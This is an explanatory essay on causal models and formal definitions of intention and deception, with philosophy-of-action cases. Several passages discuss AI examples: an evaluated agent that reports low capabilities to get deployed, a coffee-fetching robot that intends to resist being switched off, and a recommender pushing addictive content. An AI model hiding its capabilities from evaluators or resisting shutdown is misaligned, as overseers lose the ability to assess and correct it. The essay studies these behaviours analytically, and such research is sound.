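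Hitchcock defines one event as a cause of another if changing the first would change the second while we hold everything on other routes between them at its actual value. For example, a trainee assassin shoots and kills a victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had not. The trainee's shot counts as a cause of the death because the victim would have lived without that shot if we hold fixed that the supervisor did not fire.

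The third requirement matters in a case where a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. In a model with variables for the boulder's fall, the ducking and the survival, the fall does not cause the survival. If a modeller adds a variable for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head, the test allows us to hold that variable at its actual value while supposing that the boulder never fell. The hiker would then have had no warning, would not have ducked and would have died. The fall therefore counts as a cause of his survival, but only because we imagined a boulder reaching his head without having fallen. If we exclude that possibility as too remote, the fall no longer counts as a cause.

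It is much less clear whether a blocked railway track is too remote a possibility to include in the model. An engineer who knows that the right-hand track floods every spring has reason to include it, while a passenger may never have thought about it. Hitchcock notes that Lewis's later theory of causation depends on context in the same way, because it also considers only alternatives that are not too distant.

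### True in some apt model

Apt models can give different verdicts on whether an event is a cause. According to McDonald, most theories count an event as a cause if it qualifies as one in at least one apt model, while Hall requires it to qualify in all of them. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, points out that the first rule makes it hard to show that something is not a cause, since that means checking every correct model, and that the second makes it equally hard to show that something is a cause.

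McDonald objects to the first rule mainly because it produces too many causes. Suppose a model of the pigeon has one variable for whether the chip is red and another for whether she pecks. Every red chip in the factory yard is scarlet, so the model is accurate. On this model, the chip's being red caused her to peck, even though she would have ignored a crimson chip.

McDonald adapts another case from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. The Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. In McDonald's version, the greenhouse is open for only twenty minutes a day, and biscuits are available only during those same twenty minutes, in a room a twenty-minute run away, so he cannot do both. A model can then use a single variable with the values "eats biscuits" and "waters plant". On this model, eating biscuits caused the plant's death. We must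 also assume that he would do one or the other, since the variable has no value for doing neither.

Halpern's alternating models make the problem worse. If they were all apt, almost anything would cause anything.

A defender of the rule can reply that it needs a stricter notion of aptness. If apt models had to allow for every colour a chip could be, the model with the red variable would no longer be accurate. But useful everyday models would also fail, because most of them rely on some contingent facts. For example, a model in which flipping a switch turns on a light is accurate only if the wires are connected. The defender therefore has to say which facts an apt model may rely on.

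### Relative to a model

Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this problem by treating a causal verdict as relative to a model. McDonald goes further and argues that causation itself is relative to background possibilities. On this view, the chip's being red caused the pigeon to peck given what the factory makes, but not given that chips could be other shades of red. McDonald treats these two claims as compatible, with each incomplete until we add the possibilities it assumes.

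On this view, there is no fact about what caused what that is independent of the background possibilities we fix. McDonald accepts this as a disadvantage for anyone who finds such facts compelling, but considers the loss small. Once we fix those possibilities, the world determines what caused what, whatever anyone thinks or says. We choose only which of several real causal structures to pay attention to. McDonald also expects people to prefer causes that hold in ordinary surroundings, because these support predictions without requiring us to track unusual facts, such as which colours a factory makes. That would explain why one answer often seems to be the right one.

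This reply works best when people can say what they are holding fixed. For example, two engineers who disagree about the lamps may find that one of them was assuming the existing wiring. The reply is less helpful when people disagree about what should be held fixed, because the theory gives practical reasons for preferring some background possibilities without implying that any are correct.

### The same in every correct model

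Gallow wants a theory that gives the same verdict in all correct models that contain both the cause and the effect. Such a theory must specify which variables a modeller can remove from a correct model without making it incorrect.

Gallow allows a modeller to remove a background variable if every remaining equation can still produce every value of its variable. For example, suppose neuron A makes neuron E fire unless neuron C fires, so that E = min(A, 1 − C). If C is silent, we can replace it with 0, which leaves E = A. If C fires, replacing it with 1 leaves E = 0 whatever the value of A. The reduced model wrongly suggests that A never affects E, so C has to stay in the model.

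We can leave out a variable between a cause and its effect only if it passes the same test and is a simple link in a chain. This means it has only one direct cause and at most one direct effect, and no other arrow runs directly from that cause to that effect. For instance, we can leave out the current between a light switch and a lamp. But removing a variable where two causal paths meet can hide that one cause pre-empted another.

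Gallow's example is a tax cut that needs one more vote. Donors have paid both Sammy and Tammy to support it. Sammy votes yes, so Tammy, who would have voted yes if necessary, is free to vote no. A model with no variables between the donations and the result treats the two donations alike, although only Sammy's caused the tax cut to pass. Gallow considers such a model incorrect because it implies that the two influences travel along separate paths. By the same reasoning, the three-variable model of the bottle is incorrect, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock call it inadequate for that story. They similarly suggest that extra variables change a causal verdict only if they create a new path.

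The most serious difficulty for Gallow's theory is that it also requires a distinction between normal, or "default", states and departures from them. The boulder case and the tax cut can have equations of the same form, yet the payment to Sammy was a cause and the boulder's fall was not. Gallow says that no theory that uses this distinction is complete without an independent account of it, and assumes only that a neuron's default is not to fire. The default is less obvious for other things. Death is normally a departure from the default, but it may be the default for someone who has eaten poison. Two people who agree on every variable and equation could therefore still disagree about the cause.

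Gallow responds by developing the theory for simple networks of neurons, where the default is clear, and by pointing to other philosophers' attempts to define the distinction more generally. This limits the disagreement, because removing a variable does not change the defaults of the others. If two people agree on the defaults, including or omitting an inessential variable should not make them disagree about the cause.

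Gallow (2021) suggests in *A model-invariant theory of causation* that a cause passes on a departure from normal behaviour to its effect. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther consider this perhaps the strongest rival to their own theory, but argue that theirs fits our causal judgements better.

Under the later theory in Gallow's *How to Trace a Causal Process*, adding variables to a model never overturns a claim about causation, but under Halpern's definition it can turn a cause into a non-cause, even with his assumptions about normality.

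### The criteria and the war game

In the war-game equilibrium examined earlier, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. The table applies the criteria to six models of this game or a variant of it.

| Variant | Criterion | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The signaller's action has only one value, "defends" | Enough values | No. The model cannot express that the target would attack a signaller who retreated. |
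| An extra variable for bluffing, defined as being weak and defending | Distinct events | No. A signaller cannot bluff while retreating. |
| One variable with the values "signaller defends" and "target attacks" | Exclusivity | Only if we hold the target's policy fixed. |
| The signaller is either strong or weak | Exhaustivity | Only if there are no strengths in between. |
| Two rounds of play, with one variable for whether the target ever attacks | Separate times | No. An attack in the first round could affect the signaller's second action, which could affect a later attack. |
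| A variable for whether a spy tells the target the signaller's type | Serious possibilities | That depends on how likely a spy is to succeed. |

The third variant resembles the two lamps. Under its equilibrium policy, the target attacks if and only if the signaller does not defend. But the rules of the game also allow the target to attack a signaller who defends, and they specify the payoffs for that outcome.

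The last variant raises a problem for the definition of deception. We test what the target believes by supposing that the target learns the signaller's type. If we had to exclude this supposition as too remote whenever the secret was well kept, the best-kept secrets could never count as deception. The supposition is better understood as a way of testing for belief, which we can use even if the target could not easily have learned the signaller's type.

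Some models remain after we apply the criteria, and some of these give the same verdict. Suppose one model divides weak signallers into two grades, but the target gains equally from attacking either grade. With this model we can also ask whether the target believes that the signaller is not in the lowest grade, but the verdict on whether the signaller deceives the target about being strong is the same as in the coarser model. Another model leaves out the signaller's type. It correctly describes how the target responds to the signaller's action, since the target never sees the type. But it gives no verdict on whether the signaller deceives the target about being strong, because it has no variable for strength.

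The next pair of models is more troublesome. Suppose a weak signaller defends, and the target's scout has wrongly reported that the signaller is strong. Either the report or news of the defence is enough to stop the target from attacking. Let R be 1 if the scout reports strength, D be 1 if the signaller defends, and H be 1 if the target holds back. The first model has the single equation H = max(R, D). By the 2005 definition, the report and the defence are both causes of the target's holding back.

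The second model includes a lookout, whom the target sends only if the scout does not report strength. Let L be 1 if the lookout brings news of a defence. The equations are L = min(D, 1 − R) and H = max(R, L). This is a shorter form of the five-variable bottle model, with the scout in Suzy's place and the signaller in Billy's. Since the scout did report strength, the target did not send the lookout, and the signaller's defence did not cause the target to hold back.

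The two models agree on H for every combination of R and D, and both meet the requirements on values, distinct events and times. But the signaller's bluff helped to prevent an attack in the first model and had no effect in the second. If one apt model is enough, and the first is apt, the bluff was a cause. For Halpern and Hitchcock, it was a cause relative to the first model but not the second. On Gallow's view, if the target really does use its lookout this way, the first model is incorrect and the bluff was not a cause. A researcher with records of only the scout's reports, the signaller's actions and the target's decisions cannot tell whether there was a lookout.

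## Intention and whose causal model it is judged in

In the last example, whether the signaller's bluff caused the target to hold back depends on whether the target had a lookout. But the signaller may not have known about any lookout, and whether it intended this effect depends on what it believed about the target. Theories of intention therefore usually start from a model of the agent's beliefs, which may differ from a model of the facts.

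### The definition in full

Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove the agent's reason for acting as it did. Ward and colleagues formalize this test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* for a single agent that makes one decision. To apply their definition to a game, we have to treat the other players' policies as part of the environment.

The agent follows a policy π in a causal model that represents its beliefs. The modeller supplies a set of reference policies, which the agent could have followed instead. We then ask how well the agent would have done under a reference policy π′ if certain outcomes had been guaranteed.

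The guarantee is a contextual intervention, meaning one that applies only in some settings. In those settings, it gives a variable the value it would have had under π; elsewhere, the variable follows its usual equation. The restriction matters because an agent may bring about an outcome in some settings and get it by luck in others.

Let V(π) be the expected total payoff of π. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if:

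1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and for each variable in Y a set of settings in which its value is guaranteed. For O, these settings include e.
2. For some reference policy π′, V(π) ≤ V(π′ with the guarantees).
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

If the inequality holds, the agent would have done at least as well under π′ with those outcomes guaranteed, so they were its reason for preferring π. Y can contain several variables because agents often have several reasons. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Donating also signs her up to a newsletter, but the third condition excludes the newsletter because guaranteeing it would not make keeping the money more attractive.

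### A recommender that shows addictive content

In the running example of Ward and colleagues, an algorithm recommends videos to a user who is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. The algorithm observes the preference and can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches the preference. The algorithm gets 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

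Suppose the algorithm always shows addictive content, which earns it 1, while the reference policy always shows the genre the user does not want, which earns 0. If we guarantee that users who prefer comedy will watch, the reference policy earns 0.5 on average. If we also guarantee that users who prefer drama will watch, it earns 1. Both guarantees are necessary for the reference policy to earn as much as the algorithm, so the algorithm intentionally causes the user to watch in both settings.

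Now suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and this counts as watching whatever the algorithm shows. Guaranteeing the outcome in the settings where the user is asleep makes no difference, so the third condition excludes them. The algorithm benefits from the sleeping user but does not intentionally cause that outcome.

### What the definition repairs

The definition builds on a two-step definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). In the first step, an agent intends to affect a variable if it passes a test like the one above, except that the guarantee applies in every setting. In the second, the agent intends to bring about whichever value of that variable is best for it, among those it thinks its action might produce.

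They introduced the second step because of cases like one where a surgeon performs a risky operation on a patient with lung cancer and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but certainly did not intend the death.

The second step fails in the case of the sleeping user. Suppose the algorithm gets a reward of 2 when the user falls asleep and 1 for ordinary watching. The best possible outcome is then that the user falls asleep, so the algorithm counts as intending this, even though it can't influence whether it happens. It also counts as not intending ordinary watching, even though that was its reason for choosing the policy.

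The 2024 definition avoids both results because it counts only outcomes that give the agent a reason to prefer its policy to the alternative. It also handles the surgeon case, because if the patient would have died without the operation too, guaranteeing the death does not make withholding the operation more attractive.

### Choosing the reference policies

The choice of reference policy alone can determine the verdict. In the war game, Sahbane and colleagues compared always defending, which earns 2.9, with the honest policy of acting according to type, but the signaller could also always retreat. The table shows how both alternatives to always defending do against the same target.

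| Reference policy | Expected payoff | Expected payoff if no attack is guaranteed | Does the signaller intend the non-attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.8 | 3.0 | Yes, when it is weak |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 | No |

When the reference policy is to always retreat, the signaller has two reasons to defend. Defending avoids an attack, and strong signallers like defending. Guaranteeing the non-attack removes only the first reason. Because the game has a single payoff variable for each player, the definition does not count the non-attack as intended, so the signaller does not deceive anyone. If we split the signaller's payoff into one part for escaping attack and another for acting according to type, the non-attack is intended again.

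The recommender raises the same problem. Its other best policy is to show users what they prefer, which also earns 1. With that as the only reference policy, the inequality already holds without any guarantee, so the algorithm counts as intending nothing. This is partly reasonable, because the aim of getting people to watch does not explain why it chose addictive content over helpful content. But the verdict would mislead an investigator who asks whether the algorithm was trying to get people to watch.

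Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar case in which a man chooses between two jobs that each pay $1,000. The first would impress his girlfriend and the second would please his parents. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2 and working at −1. He takes the first job, for a total of 7. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is the second job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money anyway. If the reference set contains both alternatives, their definition again implies that he intends only to impress her, so including every option does not remove the need to choose a reference set.

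They argue that the choice of comparison need not be arbitrary. People often compare an action with doing nothing or with what others expect of them, and a moral standard can also supply the comparison. Suppose someone can either save George or save both Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, and they choose to save George. Compared with doing nothing, the rescuer intends only to save George. Compared with saving Tom and Jim, the rescuer also intends to avoid ruining the shoes. The second verdict is more revealing, but it depends on a view about what the rescuer ought to have considered.

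### Intended outcomes and actual causes

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. They use Halpern's later definition of actual cause, which allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values, and they assume that the background factors affecting different variables are independent. So if a change to the agent's model means that the decision no longer counts as a cause, the outcome no longer counts as intended either.

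This can happen in a variant of the recommender where the algorithm shows either a drama or a comedy. Whatever it shows puts the user in the mood for that genre, and the user watches if the programme fits the mood. The algorithm gets 2 points if the user watches and 1 point if the user is in the mood for drama, which pleases an advertiser. It shows a drama and gets 3 points. The user would also have watched a comedy, but the algorithm would have got only 2 points.

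| What we guarantee if the algorithm shows a comedy | Does the user watch? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 2 |
| A mood for drama | No, because a comedy does not fit the mood | 1 |
| Watching | Yes | 2 |
| Both | Yes | 3 |

The comedy is as good as the drama only if both are guaranteed. By the definition, the algorithm therefore intentionally causes the user to watch, even though the user would have watched anyway. This contradicts the paper's corollary that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have been the same under every policy. The proof of the theorem relies on the but-for test, which fails here.

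The theorem's conclusion still holds in this example. If we hold the mood at its actual value and suppose the algorithm had shown a comedy, the user would not have watched, so showing the drama is an actual cause. But if a modeller leaves out the mood, we can no longer hold it fixed, and in that model showing the drama did not cause the user to watch and was not intended to.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose Suzy wants the bottle to break and thinks there is an even chance that Billy will throw a rock at it too. Both throw, and her rock hits first. In the five-variable model, her throw caused the bottle to break, as she wanted. Yet if we compare throwing with not throwing, she did not intentionally cause it to break, because Billy would have broken it anyway. She would have intentionally caused it to break only if Billy had not thrown. Most people would probably find this too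 strict.

Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of outcome variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can pull a lever to send it round a loop, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches the five. In one model, a variable for the trolley hitting the man determines both whether he dies and whether the trolley stops. The person who pulls the lever then intends to hit the man but does not intend his death. In another model, a single variable represents both the collision and the death, and the death is intended because it is what stops the trolley. They consider the second model appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man surviving the collision. They conclude that intention is "very much model dependent".

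### Louis and his uncle

An example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows how the agent's model can differ from the observer's. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and gets so agitated that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, and each death has its own variable. Louis meant the drive to lead to his uncle's death at the house. An accident on the way would kill a stranger, which Louis does not want. So he did not intentionally kill either man by running him over.

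An observer who knows the victim's identity would use one variable for both deaths. In this model, setting off led to the accident, which killed the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, and he would have had no reason to set off if the death had been guaranteed. The definition therefore implies that Louis intentionally caused his uncle's death, although the observer's model describes what happened more accurately than Louis's.

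For this reason, Ward and colleagues take the model to represent the agent's own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do the same for intention, though not always for blame. They would judge the blameworthiness of a lazy doctor who has not read a warning about a drug by what the doctor should have believed.

### Testing intention by behaviour

The causal model inside an AI system is hard to examine, so Ward and colleagues also define a behavioural version of intention. Its test uses a model of the agent's actual environment and does not require knowing the agent's payoffs. We guarantee an outcome, let the agent adapt, and see whether it changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have produced a change, the agent behaviourally intends the outcome.

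They prove that behavioural and subjective intention agree under two conditions:

- The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it follows a policy with the highest possible expected payoff under every intervention.
- It follows its policy instead of the reference policy only when doing so gives it a strictly higher payoff.

The second condition deals with ties. Once we guarantee that the user will watch, the recommender earns 1 whatever it shows. If it continues to show addictive content out of habit, it will fail the test for intention. The condition excludes such habits by assuming that the agent returns to the reference policy whenever it gains nothing by departing from it. The behavioural definition does not mention reference policies, but its link to subjective intention depends on one.

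Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. It still ran to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

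They also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call an ambulance and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from CoinRun, because an extra sentence in a prompt can change more than one thing. This one may also suggest that the user has already spoken to a professional. The researchers themselves doubt the verdict in another of their tests, which involves a translation.

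### When observer and agent have different models

The behavioural test assumes that the observer and the agent share a causal model, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. It can go wrong when they don't, as in the case of Louis. He would have stayed at home if he had known that his uncle was going to die anyway, so in the observer's model he behaviourally intended the death that resulted from the accident. The theorem does not cover him, because he was not responding optimally to the real situation.

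An AI system under evaluation can be in a similar position. In an example from *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, an AI agent has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports that its capabilities are high or low, and a human decides whether to deploy it. The agent gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human can see the agent's capabilities and deploys it only if it reports them truthfully. But the agent believes that the human sees only the report and will deploy it only if it reports low capabilities. So it always reports low capabilities.

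| Model | Expected payoff of always reporting low | Expected payoff of reporting truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 1 | 0.8 |
| The human's | 0.8 | 1 |

In the agent's model, guaranteeing deployment when its capabilities are high would raise the payoff of honesty to 1, so the agent intends to get deployed by hiding those capabilities. In the human's model, honesty is already better, so the inequality holds without any guarantee and the agent intends nothing. An observer who judged intention by the true model would miss an attempt to deceive because the attempt was bound to fail.

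The behavioural test does better in this case. If the agent knew it would be deployed whatever it reported, it would no longer have a reason to hide its capabilities, and a change to honest reporting would reveal its intention. The test works here because both models have a variable for deployment. By contrast, Louis's model has no single variable for the death of the man in the road who is also his uncle.

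### Recovering the agent's model

If the two models may differ, it would help to find out the agent's model. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows that this is possible in principle. If someone's preferences between interventions satisfy certain consistency axioms, we can construct a causal model, probabilities for the background factors and a set of payoffs that together explain those preferences. The paper also shows when the causal model is unique. The model need not be true, so the method could recover Louis's mistaken one.

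Such results are hard to apply. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), Halpern and Piermont's method requires an impractically large number of choices. The paper also describes a method by Ellis and Thysen (2025) that requires observing only which action a person takes. But this method assumes that people make no mistakes when they fit a model to data, and even if they make none, it cannot distinguish certain models with the same shortest causal paths from action to outcome.

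Asking people directly is not reliable either. In an experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, people interacted with a three-variable system for 100 rounds and then drew diagrams of how they thought it worked. The diagrams predicted neither people's choices nor the probabilities they had given for the effects of interventions.

For AI agents, the best-known result is a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains with an agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A hidden variable determines which treatment works. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that B works, and so chooses A. A researcher then announces that, with probability q, an intervention will make B the treatment that works. The agent should switch to B once q + 0.2(1 − q) reaches 0.5, which happens at q = 0.375, so an observer can calculate the agent's 20%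 estimate from the value of q at which it switches.

The theorem generalises this approach. If we know an agent's payoffs, tell it about each intervention and find that it always responds almost optimally, then in almost all cases we can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its payoffs. The error shrinks as the agent's responses get closer to optimal. But an agent that responds well to every intervention must have a roughly correct model, so the theorem does not apply to agents that badly misunderstand their situation, like Louis or the AI agent under evaluation.

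*General agents contain world models* (2025) has a similar limitation. It shows how to recover the workings of an environment from an agent's goals and policy, but its stated aim is to recover the actual environment, not the agent's subjective model of it.

Some agents may have no causal model to recover. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions tend to be rewarded without learning to predict what those actions do. It starts from a legal definition of intention, which requires someone to want a result, believe that the action might bring it about and act because of that belief. Training can make such an agent favour an action that leads to a rewarded result, which looks like wanting the result. But the paper concedes that it may be a stretch to say the agent has a belief about what the action will do.

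Without interventions, even perfect records of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to identify its causal model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how often each of two treatments works in ordinary patients. A hospital then considers using it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. The paper constructs two causal models that the AI might have, and the table gives the success rates in each.

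| Situation | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, in both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, in model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, in model 2 | 80% | 40% |

The two models agree about the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is naturally at that level. They differ about how the others would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure, and the records contain no such cases. For patients on the drug, an AI with the first model would choose the second treatment, and an AI with the second model would choose the first.

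The same problem affects some claims about an AI system's intentions. Bellot and colleagues say that an AI "intends" to be fair if, according to its own model, its decision would have been just as good for a person had they belonged to a different group, such as another gender. They prove that any behaviour in a single environment is compatible with such an intention, so an observer who sees only that behaviour can never conclude that the AI intends to be unfair. Observing the AI in several environments, with different variables fixed from outside, can narrow down how it would behave in a new one. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, an observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any decision.

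## One act under several descriptions

An act may have several true descriptions, even when the observer and the agent agree about all the facts. A weak signaller that defends in the war game is digging trenches, copying a strong army and preventing an attack. Whether it deceives anyone depends on which of these it does intentionally. Philosophers of action have argued about such cases since the 1950s.

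### Intentional under a description

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe imagines a man who moves his arm, works a pump, refills the tank that supplies a house and, because the water contains poison, poisons the people who live there. He also contracts certain muscles and taps out a rhythm with the pump handle. For Anscombe, these are all true descriptions of one action, which is intentional under the first four but not under the last two.

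We can find out which ones by asking him why he is doing it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* notes that each answer is often a further description of the same action. He is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is refilling the supply. "I'm tapping out a rhythm" would not explain why he is doing any of these things.

Anscombe also says that nobody can do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first won't lead to the second. If the man learned that a closed valve was keeping the water from the house, he could go on pumping, but no longer in order to poison anyone. We apply this test by supposing that the effect will not happen, whereas we apply the formal definition of intention by supposing that it will happen anyway. Both pick out the effects that the agent's reasons depend on.

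Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows in the causal model runs from its decision, through that outcome, to one of its payoffs. This chain resembles the chain of "why" questions. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to work the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it needs to do each of these to fetch the coffee. In a model of the pump, the arrows run from the man's decision through the water supply to the deaths he wants. The rhythm leads to nothing he cares about, so he doesn't intend it.

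People are often unaware that a description of their action is true. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank, but sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, before we hold people responsible for an action under some description, we should ask whether they knew, or should have known, that the description was true.

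Calling an act intentional "under a description" can leave unclear which part of it was intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who intentionally causes himself to trip. He acts intentionally to bring about the fall, but the fall itself is involuntary, although he foresees it. The description "he caused himself to trip" is true only if both happen, so it doesn't identify which was intentional. A causal model helps a little, because it can represent the agent's decision and the fall as separate variables.

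### One event or many acts

The philosopher Donald Davidson gives a similar example in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler to the fact that he is home. Davidson counts this as one act with four descriptions. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. He concludes that a reason explains an act only under a description. The agent must favour acts of a certain kind and believe that this act, under that description, is of that kind.

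Davidson draws another argument from the grammar of action sentences. "Brutus stabbed Caesar in the back with a knife" implies that Brutus stabbed Caesar. This implication is easy to explain if the first sentence is about a single event that was a stabbing, by Brutus, of Caesar, in the back and with a knife, because the second sentence only leaves out the last two items.

In *Action and Crime* (1994), Alvin Goldman argues that such cases involve many acts. He relies on the principle that if two acts are one, whatever is true of the first is true of the second. The table gives four of his examples.

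| One description | Another description | What is true of only one |
|---|---|---|
| Ned plays the piano | Ned puts Dolly to sleep | His playing wakes Molly in another room. His putting Dolly to sleep does not. |
| John answers the phone and says "hello" | John says "hello" very loudly | A quarrel with his wife helped to cause the loud greeting. He would have said "hello" anyway. |
| John flips a switch | John alerts a burglar | He alerts the burglar with a floodlight. He does not flip the switch with it. |
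| A spy says he has come for the garbage | The spy signals who he is | The signal is secret. The remark is not. |

A defender of the one-act view can reply that "Ned's putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly" is true and only sounds odd. The legal philosopher Michael Moore says this about similar sentences, which he thinks sound odd because they repeat information. Goldman answers that the sentence about Ned repeats nothing, so the most natural explanation of its oddness is that it is false.

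The main objection to Goldman is that he counts too many acts. If John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, it seems absurd to say he did several things to her. Goldman replies that there is only one kissing, along with one kissing tenderly and one kissing on the cheek. These are acts of different types, so Mary did not get three kisses.

The University of Notre Dame's *Act individuation and basic acts* points out that Goldman still has to explain how the acts are related. On the one-act view, they are identical. Goldman can't say instead that one act causes another, because flipping the switch doesn't seem to cause the act of turning on the light. His answer is that people do some acts by doing others. Ned plays the piano by moving his fingers, and by playing the piano he puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly. The acts form a tree with the finger movements at the root.

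Goldman cites work by Holly Smith on how one act in such a tree can take on the moral status of another. An utterance is not wrong in itself, but it may become wrong if the speaker lies by making it. If the speaker's breath also frightens away a mosquito, frightening it is on a separate branch and does not become wrong.

Defenders of the one-act view can also say that one event has many aspects, and that John's quarrel caused only the loudness of his greeting. Goldman replies that these aspects are as finely divided as the acts in his own theory. The two sides then largely agree about what caused what but disagree about which things to call acts.

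### What a well-built causal model settles

Halpern and Hitchcock consider a homeowner who opens a stuck door with a solid push, and ask whether there was one event or two, a push and a hard push. They call this kind of question a "pseudoproblem". They think we should instead ask how to build a model that describes the effects of interventions correctly and unambiguously.

We can apply this to John's greeting. Let Q be 1 if he has just quarrelled with his wife and 0 if he has not. Let G be 0 if he says nothing, 1 if he says "hello" normally and 2 if he says it loudly. He greets the caller either way, so G = 1 + Q. John did quarrel with his wife, so Q = 1 and G = 2. Without the quarrel, G would have been 1. The quarrel therefore caused him to say "hello" loudly but did not cause him to say "hello", because he would have said it anyway. We reach the verdicts Goldman wanted without deciding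 whether John performed one act or two.

We can handle puzzles about timing in the same way. Suppose a queen poisons a man and dies before he does. If the killing is the same event as the poisoning, she killed him while he was still alive. If the killing lasts until his death, she is still killing him after her own death. Goldman accepts that both answers sound wrong. A causal model needs only two variables, one for the poisoning and one for the death at a later time. Halpern and Hitchcock make a similar point about a forest fire delayed by rain, where philosophers might ask whether it is the same fire that would have burned earlier.

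Good modelling only partly settles what someone intends. In Davidson's example, someone could model the light and the prowler as a single variable with the values "light on and prowler alerted" and "light off and prowler unaware". By the formal definition, Davidson would then intend to alert the prowler. But this model describes the world poorly, because it cannot represent a lit room with nobody outside. If the light and the prowler have separate variables, the definition implies that he intends only to turn on the light.

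Oedipus is a harder case. He strikes a stranger without knowing that the man is his father. No intervention could injure the stranger without injuring Oedipus's father, so a model with one variable for the injury describes every intervention correctly. As with Louis and his uncle, only the agent's own model avoids the verdict that he intends to injure his father. A modeller therefore doesn't need to settle how many acts there are, but does need to represent how the agent divides up the situation.

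### How close an effect must be

The choice between one variable and two can also be hard when the agent knows all the facts. Moral philosophers have discussed this problem in connection with the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong.

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described cave explorers who are trapped as water rises because a large man is stuck in the exit. Suppose they use a stick of dynamite to clear the exit, then claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and that his death was an unfortunate side effect. Few people would accept this excuse, because the death is too close to what they admit they intended. The problem of closeness is to explain how close an effect must be to an intended one before it counts as intended too.

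Under the formal definition, the excuse holds if the model has separate variables for the explosion's effect on the man's body and for his death. Guaranteeing his death would not free the explorers, since his body would still block the exit. If a single variable represents both, the explorers intend his death. The two models of the looping trolley differed in the same way.

One solution is to count as intended every effect that the agent considers almost certain, which lawyers call indirect intent. In an example Ward and colleagues mention, someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the aircraft would, by this standard, intend to murder the passengers. Their own definition covers only direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome, either for itself or as a means. In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that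 the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He does not directly intend to destroy the car, because he would burn down the garage even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

Indirect intent gives a sensible verdict on the bomber, but it removes the distinction that the doctrine of double effect relies on, because a foreseen and certain side effect would always count as intended.

Another solution is to use the test from the previous examples and give two descriptions a single variable if no intervention could bring about one without the other. Nobody could survive being blown to pieces, so the explorers intend the man's death. Alice could have parked elsewhere, so Bob does not intend to destroy her car. But this test is too lenient in a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which a pilot bombs civilians to make their government surrender. For his plan to work, the civilians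 only have to seem dead until the war ends. People can seem dead without being dead, so by this test he does not intend their deaths.

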